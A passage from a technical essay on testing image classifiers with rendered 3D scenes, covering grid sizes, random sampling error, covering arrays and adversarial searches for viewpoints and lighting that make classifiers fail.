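| InternVL3-8B | 92.8 | 68.4 | 0.62 | 79.0 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.5 | 64.3 | 0.58 | 76.4 | 0.68 |
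| YOLO11x | 78.0 | 54.7 | 0.49 | 56.9 | 0.51 |

Accuracy falls at night for all six models, but the day and night scores measure different things. The daytime results omit F1, apparently because every daytime image counts as showing a visible person. If so, a model that always answered 1 ("visible") would score 100% by day. At night, some images are labelled "not visible" because the person is too hard to make out, and the same model would get all of these wrong.

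Gemma-3-4B seems to behave much like a model that always answers 1. At 5.4 metres at night, its accuracy is 92.7% and its macro-F1 is 0.51. If about 93% of those images are labelled "visible", always answering 1 would give 93% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.48. Gemma-3-4B's night accuracy is therefore poor evidence of good night vision, even though it is the highest in the table. Reporting how many visible people each model finds, and how often it reports a person whom nobody could see, would make day and night easier to compare.

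The night labels contain errors too. People labelled 2,000 images, and an automatic classifier trained on part of this set labelled the rest. In cross-validation it agreed with the human labels 90.5% of the time. If the remaining labels are about as accurate, even a perfect observer would score only around 90%, so small differences between the best models are weak evidence that one is better.

The night-vision results are the most informative about lighting. The software computes these images from the dark ones, so they contain no new information about the scene. GPT-4o-mini nevertheless gains 12 points on them, and InternVL3-8B nearly 11. If the labels in the two sets are comparable, this suggests that the dark images often contain enough information to find the person, and that these models fail to use it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses 4 points, so brightening the image first does not help every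 model.

Even in daylight, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy falls from 99.0% at 5.4 metres to 73.8% at 23 metres, and YOLO11x's falls from 95.1% to 53.5%. Gemma-3n-E2B is still 98.8% accurate at the longest distance, though its daytime score has the same weakness as Gemma-3-4B's.

All the multimodal models here are small, with roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the GPT-4o-mini version dates from July 2024. The leading models of 2026 may do considerably better.

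## How many images a full grid needs

The sofa grid had 15 cells because it varied only two angles. Adding five sofa colours would make 75 cells, and five lamp strengths on top of those would make 375. Each new variable repeats the whole existing grid once for each of its values. If variable $i$ has $k_i$ values, a grid over $n$ variables therefore needs

$$N = k_1 \times k_2 \times \dots \times k_n$$

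images per object, or $k^n$ if every variable has $k$ values.

The table gives this count for a single object. The times assume 100 images per second, roughly the speed that Leclerc and colleagues reached with many processors.

| Variables | Images at 5 values each | Time | Images at 10 values each | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | under 1 second | 100 | 1 second |
| 4 | 625 | 6 seconds | 10,000 | 100 seconds |
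| 6 | 15,625 | 2.6 minutes | 1 million | 2.8 hours |
| 9 | 2.0 million | 5.4 hours | 1 billion | 116 days |
| 13 | 1.2 billion | 141 days | 10 trillion | 3,170 years |

With ten values per variable, a renderer ten times as fast can cover only one more variable in the same time. Rendering time also grows with the number of objects, but only in proportion. Rendering a full grid of the nine variables in *MAPS*, at ten values each, would take over 800 years for all 2,618 of its objects.

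### Thirteen variables at a thousand values

The best-known version of this count comes from Yuille and Liu, who consider a program that renders one object using 13 parameters. In a 2018 workshop talk, *When Big Datasets are Not Enough*, Yuille lists them: four for the camera (azimuth, elevation, tilt and distance), four for the lighting, one each for texture and material, and three for the layout of the scene. With 1,000 values for each parameter, the program can produce $1{,}000^{13} = 10^{39}$ different images. Producing them all at 100 images per second would take about $3 \times 10^{29}$ years.

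In the preprint, Yuille and Liu describe this as "10^30 orders of magnitude larger than any existing dataset", which is a mistake. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so $10^{30}$ of them would be a 1 followed by $10^{30}$ zeros. They presumably mean $10^{30}$ times larger, or 30 orders of magnitude, which is correct for a dataset of a billion images. They also estimate that a person sees a billion images a year, at 30 per second.

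A thousand values is more than most of these variables need. It divides the azimuth into steps of 0.36°, so neighbouring images would look almost identical. But even five values per variable would give 1.2 billion images.

Thirteen variables, however, is a modest number. A single "texture" parameter has to represent every pattern that could cover the object, and a lamp's position is really three numbers. In his talk, Yuille counts 12 lighting parameters for scenes with several simple objects, plus 7 for each object's size, location, rotation and colour. With five objects there are 47 parameters, and trying five values of each gives about $7 \times 10^{32}$ scenes. Objects can also hide one another. If an object has 20 parts and each can be visible or hidden, there are about a million ways to cover it.

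### The argument against finite test sets

Yuille and Liu call this growth a combinatorial explosion and argue that it undermines the usual way of testing vision models. Developers score a model on a finite sample of images and assume that the sample represents the images the model will be used on. If the number of possible scenes grows exponentially with the number of variables, any sample of practical size contains only a tiny share of them. Yuille and Liu conclude that it cannot represent the whole, so the average score on it may mean little. They would rather look for the worst cases, especially where a mistake could be disastrous, as with self-driving cars or cancer diagnosis. Yuille's group had already claimed in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (2017) that there will never be enough data to train or test "black box vision algorithms".

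They allow an exception for medical images, which vary comparatively little in context. For example, the pancreas is always close to the duodenum. More usefully for testers, they also accept that a grid works if the causes of failure are known and few.

Their example is stereo vision, which estimates depth by matching points between the images from two cameras placed side by side. Researchers know that shiny, blank and transparent surfaces make this hard. A highlight on a shiny surface shifts when the camera moves, a blank wall has no distinctive points to match, and a window shows whatever is behind it. Yuille's team built virtual scenes in which they could set each of these three factors to eight levels, from easy to hard, and used them to test five stereo methods. A full grid over the three factors has only $8^3 = 512$ settings.

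The methods with the best overall scores did not always do well on the difficult surfaces. The correlation between overall performance and performance at high difficulty was 0.25 for shiny surfaces, 0.41 for blank ones and 0.43 for transparent ones. With only five methods, these correlations are very uncertain, but they fit the claim that a method with a good average can still have a specific weakness.

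The stereo test drew its viewpoints at random instead of adding them to the grid. A tester of classifiers can do the same by putting a few suspected hazards in the grid and drawing every other variable at random for each image. With 20 random draws at each of 512 settings, the test needs 10,240 images, no matter how many other variables there are. The tester still has to know which variables belong in the grid. For stereo, the list follows from how the matching works, but Yuille and Liu think most visual tasks have no such short list.

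### What a random sample can estimate

For the average score, the size of the space turns out not to matter. If a tester draws $N$ scenes independently from a stated distribution and the classifier's true accuracy over that distribution is $A$, the standard error of the measured accuracy has the same form as for the sofa's detection rate:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}}.$$

Neither $n$ nor $k$ appears in this formula. With $A = 0.7$ and 10,000 scenes, the standard error is 0.46 percentage points, so a 95% interval is about 0.9 points either way. The standard error is the same for 3 variables as for 13, and it would be the same for a sample from all $10^{39}$ of Yuille and Liu's images. Likewise, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a country of 300 million as for one of 3 million. Rendering the 10,000 scenes takes 100 seconds, compared with 3,170 years for the ten-value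 grid.

So, for averages, a sample can be representative even if it covers a vanishing share of the scenes. Collections of photographs may seem to show otherwise, but they are unrepresentative because of the photographers' habits described earlier, which bias a sample of any size. In a rendered test, the tester controls the distribution and can draw from it fairly. The distribution may still be a poor match for the scenes the model will be used on, and a larger sample would not fix that. A larger sample also would not make results for one object apply to others, because that requires drawing objects at random too.

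A random sample can also do more than estimate one overall average. Suppose the tester divides the range of each variable into tenths and looks at parts of the same 10,000 images:

| Part of the sample | Images in it (about) | Standard error at 70% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of one variable's range | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| One combination of tenths for two variables | 100 | 4.6 |
| One combination for three variables | 10 | 14.5 |
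| One combination for four variables | 1 | 45.8 |

The sample therefore gives good estimates of each variable's individual effect and adequate estimates of most large two-way interactions, but very little information about particular combinations of three or more values.

Checking so many parts also produces false alarms. Thirteen variables form 78 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of tenths, which makes 7,800 cells. Even if no variable had any effect, ten to twenty of those cells would fall more than three standard errors below the average by chance. Rendering new images for each suspicious cell would separate real weaknesses from chance results.

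### Failures too rare to turn up

Suppose a classifier labels all $N$ random scenes correctly. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this happening is $(1-p)^N$. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

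Ten thousand correct answers in a row thus rule out a failure rate above about 0.03%. A rate of 0.03% would still mean failures on 3 billion scenes in the ten-value grid.

Those scenes may have something in common. For example, a detector might miss a sofa only when the camera is in the highest tenth of its range, the distance in the farthest tenth, the lamp in the weakest tenth and the fabric in the darkest tenth. If the tester draws each variable uniformly and independently, these scenes fill $0.1^4$, or 1/10,000, of the space. The probability that a sample of 10,000 scenes contains none of them is $(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 37\%$.

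More generally, a failure that occurs only when $m$ variables are each in one particular tenth of their range fills $10^{-m}$ of the space. The tester needs about $3 \times 10^m$ images for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. That is 30,000 images (5 minutes) for four variables, 3 million (8 hours) for six and 300 million (35 days) for eight.

This count also grows exponentially, but with $m$, the number of variables the failure depends on, rather than $n$, the number the tester can vary. If most failures of vision models depend on two to four variables, random sampling will find them with a reasonable number of images, even in a space with 47 variables. If many depend on eight or more, Yuille and Liu's pessimism is justified. The value of $m$ matters more to their conclusion than whether the total is $10^{13}$ or $10^{39}$, but there seems to be no good measurement of it for classifiers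 on rendered scenes.

A tester can hit a rare failure without noticing it. A classifier with 70% accuracy makes about 9,000 errors on 30,000 images, and the three that come from the rare region look like all the others. To recognise the region, the tester needs enough images from it to see that nearly all of them fail. Ten would not be enough, because there are about 7 million ways to choose four of the 13 variables and one tenth of the range of each. At an ordinary error rate of 30%, around 40 of these combinations would show ten failures out of ten by chance. Twenty images per combination would remove nearly all of these false alarms but would take 200,000 images in total, or about half an hour of rendering.

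Yuille and Liu are right that an average score gives almost no protection against rare failures. A failure in 1/10,000 of scenes changes the average by at most 0.01 percentage points, far less than the sampling error. Such a failure matters much more when a car misses a child than when a shopping app misses a dark sofa in a dim room. Scoring models by their single worst case wouldn't distinguish them well either, because almost any classifier probably fails somewhere in a space this large, so nearly all would have the same worst score. It would be more useful to compare the size of the failing region and how ordinary its scenes are.

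### When the space is effectively smaller

The figure $k^n$ counts every scene separately, but a classifier that recognises a chair from an azimuth of 40° will usually recognise it from 41°. How much this reduces the number of images needed depends on how quickly the classifier's output can change as the scene varies.

Scale every variable to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that changing every variable by at most $r$ changes the margin, the correct class's lead in raw score, by at most $Lr$. If one tested scene has margin $M > 0$, the classifier must then also be right on every scene that differs from it by less than

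$$r = \frac{M}{L}$$

in each variable. With $M = 5$ and $L = 20$ (invented numbers), $r$ is 0.25. Two values per variable, at 0.25 and 0.75, would then cover essentially the whole range, and 13 variables would need only $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ images. With $M = 1$, however, $r$ is 0.05, each variable needs ten values and the total is back to 10 trillion.

The tester can't learn $L$ from a finite sample, since the output might change sharply between two tested scenes. Such changes do occur on individual images, where the one-pixel shifts mentioned earlier changed some models' predictions. Averages over many scenes are probably smoother than single labels, because a small shift that causes an error on one image can correct an error on another. But even an average can fall quickly, as the sofa's score did between elevations of 30° and 60° at azimuth 135°.

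Smoothness reduces $k$, and $n$ is smaller when some variables don't affect the classifier. If only 5 of the 13 variables matter, ten values of each need 100,000 images, which take 17 minutes. The tester can fix the other eight or draw them at random. Random draws are safer because if one of the eight does matter, it will cause extra errors that a fixed, harmless setting would hide.

Results like those from *MAPS* can help the tester choose how many values to give each variable. In *MAPS*, camera distance had a large effect and lamp azimuth a small one, so a tester might use ten distances and three lamp azimuths. But a variable with a weak average effect may still matter, because averaging can hide an interaction like the one between lamp and camera direction.

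### Space-filling samples

A random sample leaves gaps and clusters by chance. Space-filling designs spread the scenes more evenly. Latin hypercube sampling, described earlier, is one such design and puts exactly one scene in each slice of every variable's range. Other designs choose scenes so that the two most similar ones are as different as possible.

Spreading the samples evenly usually makes the estimated average more precise. In a large Latin hypercube sample, the variables' separate effects almost cancel out, so the remaining error comes mainly from interactions and other irregularities. If separate effects explain 20% of the variation between images, the standard error is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.8}$, which reduces it by about 11%. This small gain requires no extra images.

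Latin hypercube sampling guarantees even coverage only of each variable separately. In an extreme case, all the scenes could lie along a diagonal, with the camera high whenever it is far away and low whenever it is near. Every slice would contain exactly one scene, but no scene would have a camera that is both high and near. A draw that uneven is very improbable, but smaller gaps in the coverage of particular pairs of variables are common.

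No design can fill a 13-dimensional space with an affordable number of scenes. Suppose every possible scene must lie within a distance $r$ of some tested scene in all 13 variables, again scaled from 0 to 1. Each tested scene accounts for a box with sides of at most $2r$, and the $N$ boxes together must fill the space, so

$$N(2r)^{13} \geq 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \geq \frac{1}{2} N^{-1/13}.$$

For $N = 10{,}000$, $r$ is at least 0.246. However the tester chooses the 10,000 scenes, some possible scene differs from each of them by about a quarter of the range in at least one variable. Reducing $r$ to 0.1 takes at least $5^{13}$ scenes, which is exactly the size of the five-value grid. The full grid is therefore the most efficient design by this measure, but it still contains too many scenes to test.

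### Covering arrays

A covering array is a minimal list of tests that includes every combination of values for any $t$ of the variables, rather than for all of them (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018, *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*). The number $t$ is called the strength. An array of strength 2 covers all pairs of values, and one of strength 3 covers all triples. When $t$ equals the number of variables, the array is the full grid. Covering arrays grew out of orthogonal arrays, which, according to *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017), the statistician Rao first studied in the 1940s.

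With three variables of two values each, four scenes cover every pair, while the full grid has eight:

| Sofa | Camera | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Low | Bright |
| Red | High | Dim |
| White | Low | Dim |
| White | High | Bright |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. If the detector fails on every red sofa seen from above, it will fail on the second scene, but if it fails on those sofas only in bright light, it will pass all four scenes.

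For 13 variables at ten values, any two variables alone have 100 combinations, so covering all pairs takes at least 100 scenes. By the same reasoning, triples take at least 1,000. With this many variables, no array actually reaches either minimum, but a simple construction comes fairly close. Number the variables from 0 to 12 and pretend for a moment that each has 13 values, also numbered from 0 to 12. For every choice of two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 12, render the scene in which variable $j$ takes the value

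$$(a + jb) \bmod 13,$$

the remainder after dividing by 13. Suppose the tester wants variable $i$ to have value $u$ and variable $j$ to have value $v$. Because 13 is prime, exactly one choice of $a$ and $b$ achieves this. The $13^2 = 169$ scenes therefore contain every pair of values once. The real variables have only ten values, so the tester replaces values 10, 11 and 12 with any of the others, and no pair is lost. Adding a third number $c$ and using $a + jb + j^2c$ covers all triples in $13^3 = 2{,}197$ scenes.

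Testers can generate covering arrays with existing software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists ACTS, AETG, PICT and CASA among the tools that do this, and the US standards institute NIST keeps an online database of covering arrays.

A random sample also contains every pair eventually. The last column below gives the approximate number of random scenes for a 95% chance of including all combinations:

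| Combinations covered | Number of them | Minimum scenes | Scenes in the construction above | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 7,800 | 100 | 169 | 1,190 |
| Triples | 286,000 | 1,000 | 2,197 | 15,600 |
| Fours | 7.15 million | 10,000 | 28,561 | 188,000 |

The arrays need about a seventh as many scenes as random sampling does. At 100 images per second, that saves ten seconds for pairs and a little over two minutes for triples, which hardly justifies the trouble. Random sampling also has another advantage, which is that it gives a valid estimate of the average. Arrays are much more useful when each test is slow. If one test is a simulated drive lasting a minute, covering the pairs takes under 3 hours with the array and about 20 hours with random scenes.

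A covering array can miss some failures. The 169 scenes contain at most 17% of the combinations for any three variables, and the 2,197 scenes contain at most 22% for any four. The array that covers all triples would therefore probably miss the sofa failure that needed a high, distant camera, a weak lamp and dark fabric. It would also miss a narrow failure between two of the ten values, although the tester can reduce this risk by drawing each value at random from within its tenth of the range.

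Arrays are also less suitable for testing classifiers than for testing software. Tuncali and colleagues cite studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of software failures. A faulty program typically fails whenever a certain combination occurs, so testing that combination once is enough. A dim lamp and a distant camera might together lower a classifier's accuracy from 70% to 40%, but one or two images with that pair of values could not show the drop. The classifier would often be right anyway, and an error could just as easily come from one of the other 11 variables.

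### Covering arrays on vision models

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali and colleagues, 2019) used covering arrays to test a simulated driving system that included a neural network for vision. Some scene variables, such as the colours of other cars, took values from a finite list, while others varied continuously. The covering array explored the listed values, and a search then adjusted the continuous ones to make the system break a stated requirement. Tuncali and colleagues consider covering arrays a good fit for neural detectors and classifiers, but they note that testers typically combine them with uniform random sampling because some faults involve more variables than the array covers.

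*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies the idea to existing images. It divides test images into those whose pairs of values all occur in the training data and those with at least one new pair, then measures a classifier's accuracy on each group at different angles of rotation. This could help someone testing with rendered scenes decide which combinations to try first, if the training photographs have similar annotations.

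Measuring how many failures an array misses requires a full grid for comparison. Wan and Wang (2026) built one in *M³-Test* for models that answer questions about photographs. They distorted each photograph in five ways, such as blur and JPEG compression, and each question in five ways, such as typing errors, with each distortion at four strengths. That makes $5 \times 4 \times 5 \times 4 = 400$ combined conditions for each of 1,500 questions. They ran four models on all of these, plus the undistorted and singly distorted versions, and collected 2.6 million answers. Because they used distorted photographs, the exact figures may not carry over to rendered scenes.

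For each of the two Qwen models, Wan and Wang selected the questions that it answered correctly without distortion and under all 40 single distortions. Fewer than 0.6% of the tests that combined distortions on these questions failed, but 26–29% of the questions failed under at least one combination. A tester who saw only the average would have missed how widely the failures were spread, which is the kind of problem that worries Yuille and Liu. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again.

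They then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations. The figures are the share of vulnerable questions that each method exposed in the Qwen models:

| Method | Vulnerable questions found (%) |
|---|---|
| Covering array for pairs | 53–57 |
| Strongest distortions first | 65–68 |
| Order learned from other models' results | about 80 |

The array's four variables were the type and strength of the image distortion and of the text distortion. It needed at least 25 tests because the two distortion types alone form 25 pairs. It could easily miss a failure that depends on all four variables. The array also included as many tests of weak distortions as of strong ones, although strong ones cause more failures.

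Starting with the strongest distortions is an improvement that takes few tests, but it also misses some failures. Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations of maximum strengths, 11–14% still failed under some other combination. The rule is also harder to apply to rendered scenes. A tester can start with the dimmest lamp and the farthest camera, as long as people still recognise the object. But no azimuth is the "strongest", and the sofa's hardest direction at one elevation was its easiest at another.

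The learned order did best, and Wan and Wang tested it on photographs they had not used to derive it. But deriving it required complete results for other models, which were available only because 400 conditions are few enough to run in full.

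## Searching for failures when the grid is too large

An adaptive search renders some scenes, records the output of the model under test and uses the results so far to choose the next scene. Unlike Wan and Wang's learned order, it needs no results from other models. It works only if the results so far help predict where the errors are, for instance if the probability of the correct label falls gradually as the camera approaches a bad viewpoint.

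An adaptive search can need far fewer images than random sampling. In the earlier example, the detector misses a sofa only when the camera is high and distant, the lamp is weak and the fabric is dark. Random sampling would need about 30,000 images to find that failure. Suppose each of those four conditions also lowers the detector's confidence slightly on its own. The tester can then try ten values of each of the 13 variables in turn, keep the value that gives the lowest confidence each time, and reach the failure within 130 images. But if confidence stays high until all four conditions hold, an adaptive search has no guidance and does no better than random sampling.

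A search can also get stuck before it finds the lowest score. For example, a simple search of the sofa table could start in one cell and keep moving to the lowest-scoring neighbour, one step away in azimuth or elevation, until no neighbour scores lower than the current cell. From azimuth 180° and elevation 30°, where the score is 0.588, it moves to elevation 60° (0.148) and then to azimuth 135° (0.100), the lowest score in the table. From azimuth 270° and elevation 0°, it never moves, because the score there is 0.319 and both neighbours score higher. Of the 14 possible starting cells, ten lead to the lowest score, three lead to 0.319 and one leads to 0.713.

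### The adversarial examiner

Shu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, proposed testing a classifier with a program that looks for the scenes on which it does worst. With $z_i$ for the $i$-th of $N$ objects, $y_i$ for its correct class and $A(z_i)$ for its allowed settings, the score is

$$E = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{s \in A(z_i)} L\big(f(g(z_i, s)), y_i\big).$$

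The loss $L$ is a number that rises as the classifier's output gets worse. Shu and colleagues used the negative of the probability assigned to the correct label, so the loss is greatest when that probability is lowest. The formula takes the loss in the worst allowed scene for each object, then averages these losses over the objects. Suppose the correct label receives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in three scenes of one object and 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 in three scenes of another (invented numbers). The average probability over all six scenes is 0.72, while the average over each object's worst scene is 0.40.

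Computing the true maximum would require a full grid. Shu and colleagues described each scene with 12 variables but fixed the sun's three angles at random, which left nine for the search. These were the strength of the sun, the strength, distance, azimuth and elevation of a lamp, and the distance, azimuth, elevation and roll of the camera. At 100 values each, the nine variables make $10^{18}$ combinations per object. The examiner has 500 steps to find a bad one, and repeats the same loop at each step:

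1. The searcher proposes values for the nine variables.
2. Blender renders the object with those values.
3. The classifier labels the image, and the program computes the loss.
4. The searcher uses the new result to update its next proposal.

The examiner needs the classifier's label probabilities but no access to its internal parameters. The better-known kind of adversarial attack starts from one photograph and changes its pixels slightly until the classifier makes an error, so it searches only near that image. The examiner can start anywhere in the space of scenes.

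### Two ways to choose the next scene

One of the two searchers uses Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model called a Gaussian process is fitted to the losses recorded so far. For every untested scene $s$, it gives a predicted loss $\mu(s)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(s)$, which is small near tested scenes and large far from them. The searcher then tests the scene with the highest value of

$$a(s) = \mu(s) + \kappa\,\sigma(s),$$

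where $\kappa$ sets how strongly it favours unexplored scenes. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, and one scene has a predicted loss of 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.05, while another has 0.40 with an uncertainty of 0.20. With $\kappa = 2$, the values of $a(s)$ are 0.70 and 0.80, so the searcher tests the second scene even though the first looks harder. This willingness to explore helps it escape from places like the 0.319 cell in the sofa table.

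The other searcher uses reinforcement learning, which means that it learns by trial and reward. A small neural network chooses the nine values one after another, and each choice can depend on the earlier ones:

$$P(s) = \prod_{j=1}^{9} P(s_j \mid s_1, \dots, s_{j-1}).$$

The reward for a scene is its loss. After a batch of $B$ scenes with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_B$, the program adjusts the network's parameters in the direction

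$$\frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} R_b \,\nabla \log P(s_b).$$

Over many batches, this makes the examiner more likely to propose high-loss scenes. If bright light causes higher loss than dim light, for example, the examiner gradually proposes bright light more often. This happened with a 3D model of a lamp. The probability of the correct label averaged around 80% over random scenes and fell as the examiner moved towards brighter light.

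Shu and colleagues expected Bayesian optimisation to need fewer images than reinforcement learning. However, its calculations slow down as more scenes are tested, while each step of reinforcement learning takes the same amount of computing throughout the search.

### What the examiner found

Shu and colleagues tested two classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet34, on objects from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models. The table gives the mean probability of the correct label across objects from 55 classes:

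| Classifier | Searcher | Start (%) | 100 steps (%) | 300 steps (%) | 500 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | Reinforcement learning | 69.03 | 68.58 | 38.86 | 13.13 |
| ResNet34 | Bayesian optimisation | 64.19 | 54.89 | 48.07 | 45.55 |
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 63.98 | 65.91 | 18.92 | 2.27 |
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimisation | 60.05 | 43.58 | 29.98 | 25.43 |

Bayesian optimisation made more progress in the first 100 steps, but reinforcement learning ended with much lower scores. The starting scores for the same classifier differ by 4 to 5 points, which is about what one would expect from random scenes with so few objects, and the later falls are much larger.

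However, these scores don't match the formula, which takes the greatest loss for each object. The published algorithm returns the loss at the last step instead. If it kept the greatest loss found so far, AlexNet's mean probability could never rise, but the mean rose from 63.98% to 65.91% during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

This flaw probably affects Bayesian optimisation more. Its last scene may be one it tested only because the result was uncertain, even if it had already found a much harder one. The reinforcement learner settles on hard scenes, so its last scene is usually hard too. The two methods may also have used different numbers of images. If each of the reinforcement learner's steps was a whole batch of 32, it used 16,000 images per object, compared with 500 for Bayesian optimisation, but Shu and colleagues do not state how they counted. The results therefore can't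 show which search method is better.

The study also lacks the most useful baseline, the worst of 500 random scenes. If just 1% of an object's scenes push the probability of the correct label close to zero, 500 random scenes have a $1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99\%$ chance of including at least one of them. The results are good evidence that the searchers learnt to concentrate on hard scenes, but not that they found harder scenes than random sampling would have.

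Failures were easier to find for barrels and bowls than for aeroplanes, because barrels and bowls both look like plain discs from below. People might also confuse them from that angle. Aeroplanes have distinctive features from every angle.

### A planted weakness and fewer training views

To check whether the examiner could find a known weakness, Shu and colleagues trained a ResNet34 only on views between 30° below and 30° above the horizontal. They then ran the reinforcement learner for 250 steps on a can, allowing elevations from −90° to 90°. When they plotted 100 of its scenes with 100 random ones, the errors formed two large groups, one of views from above and the other of views from below.

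The search found the planted weakness, but this was an easy test. If the tester draws the elevation uniformly from the allowed range, two thirds of the scenes fall outside the trained views, so ten random images would probably have revealed the problem. Planting a weakness that fills 1/10,000 of the space would show much more clearly whether the search is worth using.

In another experiment, Shu and colleagues varied the number of training images of each object and searched for 200 steps:

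| Training images per object | Reinforcement learning (%) | Bayesian optimisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.81 | 49.79 |
| 5 | 57.43 | 43.06 |
| 2 | 35.05 | 22.19 |
| 1 | 18.92 | 10.92 |

They conclude that the amount and variety of training data matter, which is surely right. But they give no average-case scores for the classifiers trained on fewer images, so it's unclear how much of the decline comes from weaknesses that only a search would find. All four classifiers also trained for the same number of passes through the data, so the one with a single image per object received only a tenth as much training as the one with ten.

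The choice of objects affects all these results. The formula averages over randomly drawn objects, but Shu and colleagues tested one object per class, choosing the one the classifier recognised with the highest probability. The scores for typical objects would probably be lower.

The classifiers were also trained on renders made in the same way as the test images, so unfamiliar graphics can't explain the failures. But a classifier trained on photographs may fail in quite different scenes. The results therefore demonstrate the method more than they provide evidence about classifiers in use.

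Changing the sign of the loss makes the same program search for the easiest view. For a piano, it found a scene where the probability of the correct label reached 100%. The 2026 check of the *MAPS* meshes, described earlier, also searched for recognisable scenes. It is sensible to search for both failures and easy views of each object, because an object that the classifier never recognises may have a faulty 3D model.

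### Gradients through the renderer

The examiner treats the renderer and the classifier as closed boxes. A differentiable renderer also calculates how each pixel would change if a scene variable changed slightly. Combining this with the classifier's own derivatives gives the effect of each scene variable on the loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial s_j},$$

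where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$. The search then moves all the variables a little in the direction that raises the loss and renders again.

The main advantage is that one forward and one backward calculation give the derivatives for every variable. The nudging method described earlier takes two renders per variable, or 20,000 renders for 10,000 variables. Gradients are therefore most useful when the tester wants to adjust many variables, such as the position of every corner in a mesh.

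Gradient methods have worked less well with only a few variables. The gradient method had a low success rate in the comparison by Alcorn and colleagues. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, also found that gradient descent struggled in their scenes, which they attribute to the small number of variables. A gradient only gives information about scenes close to the current one, so the search can get stuck, and with few variables there may be few ways out.

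Combining gradients with random exploration can reduce this problem. *Adversarial Robustness in Discontinuous Spaces via Alternating Sampling Descent* (2023) describes a method that samples a group of scenes, improves each one by following its gradient, and uses the improved scenes to decide where to sample the next group. It can search over pose, lighting and materials, and it beat existing methods in the paper's own tests.

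### Evolution close to a correct view

Evolution strategies need no gradients. They make random changes to a scene, keep the versions that the classifier handles worst and use those to produce the next generation. *CMA-Search*, by Madan and colleagues, applies one of the standard versions to scenes with a single object:

1. Start from a scene that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Draw a group of nearby scenes from a normal distribution centred on the current one.
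3. Render them all and stop if the classifier mislabels any of them.
4. Otherwise, sort them by the probability of the correct label.
5. Move the centre towards the lowest-scoring scenes, and stretch the distribution in the directions that led to them.
6. Repeat, for at most 15 generations.

The last part of step 5 lets the search account for two variables that matter together. For example, if the hardest scenes have cameras that are both higher and closer, the search will draw more scenes like that.

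Madan and colleagues trained their classifiers on about half a million renders of ShapeNet objects in 11 categories, with camera and light settings drawn evenly from fixed ranges. The search stayed within those ranges, so any errors it found can't be due to kinds of viewpoint or lighting missing from the training data, as the sofa results might be. Each scene uses 10 numbers for the camera and 11 for each of up to four lights.

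The latest version of the paper, Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*, reports errors near 71% of the correctly classified scenes when the search moved the camera and 42% when it changed the lights. The lighting figure was 33% in the first version, *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting fool both CNNs* (2021). The version of the paper cited above for its gradient tests gives results for seven networks:

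| Network | Accuracy on unseen 3D models (%) | Errors found by moving the camera (%) | Errors found by changing the lights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 70 | 71 | 42 |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 70 | 58 | 36 |
| Anti-aliased network | 74 | 45 | 40 |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 72 | 53 | 25 |
| ViT | 59 | 85 | 65 |
| DeiT | 64 | 85 | 51 |
| DeiT, distilled | 65 | 86 | 55 |

Madan and colleagues measured each rate on 20 starting images and repeated this ten times. With 200 independent starting images, a rate of 71% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the gap between the two versions of ResNet18 is probably real.

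The high rates are less surprising given the figures in the accuracy column. The three transformers (ViT and the two versions of DeiT) have the lowest accuracy and the highest rates of nearby errors when the camera moves. If a classifier mislabels 30–40% of all scenes, a search that tries 150 scenes, the total if each generation has ten, will often find an error. Madan and colleagues also saw no clear pattern in where the errors lay, so there should be some near most starting points.

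The closeness of the errors is more striking. For ResNet18, the camera position changed by an average of 1.83% of its range. The camera was between 0.5 and 8 units from the centre of the scene, so if "range" means the 16-unit diameter of the largest sphere, the average change was about 0.3 units. Moving the camera sideways by that much turns the view by about 4° at a distance of 4 units and about 16° at 1 unit. The change is therefore subtle for most camera positions, but not for the closest ones.

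Madan and colleagues also tried the method on ImageNet photographs, using a model that estimates how a photographed scene would look from a slightly different position. They found errors by both ResNet18 and CLIP. This test doesn't show how common such errors are, because it gives only examples and leaves out blurred views. The 2025 version of the paper reports that the findings also extend to CO3D, the collection of object videos described earlier.

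### Searching for a whole region of bad viewpoints

A single bad viewpoint may be hard to reproduce, because nobody can hold a real camera in exactly the right place. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, therefore searched for a region in which most viewpoints cause an error. They described the camera with six numbers $v$, three for its rotation and three for its position, and looked for the distribution $p(v)$ that maximises

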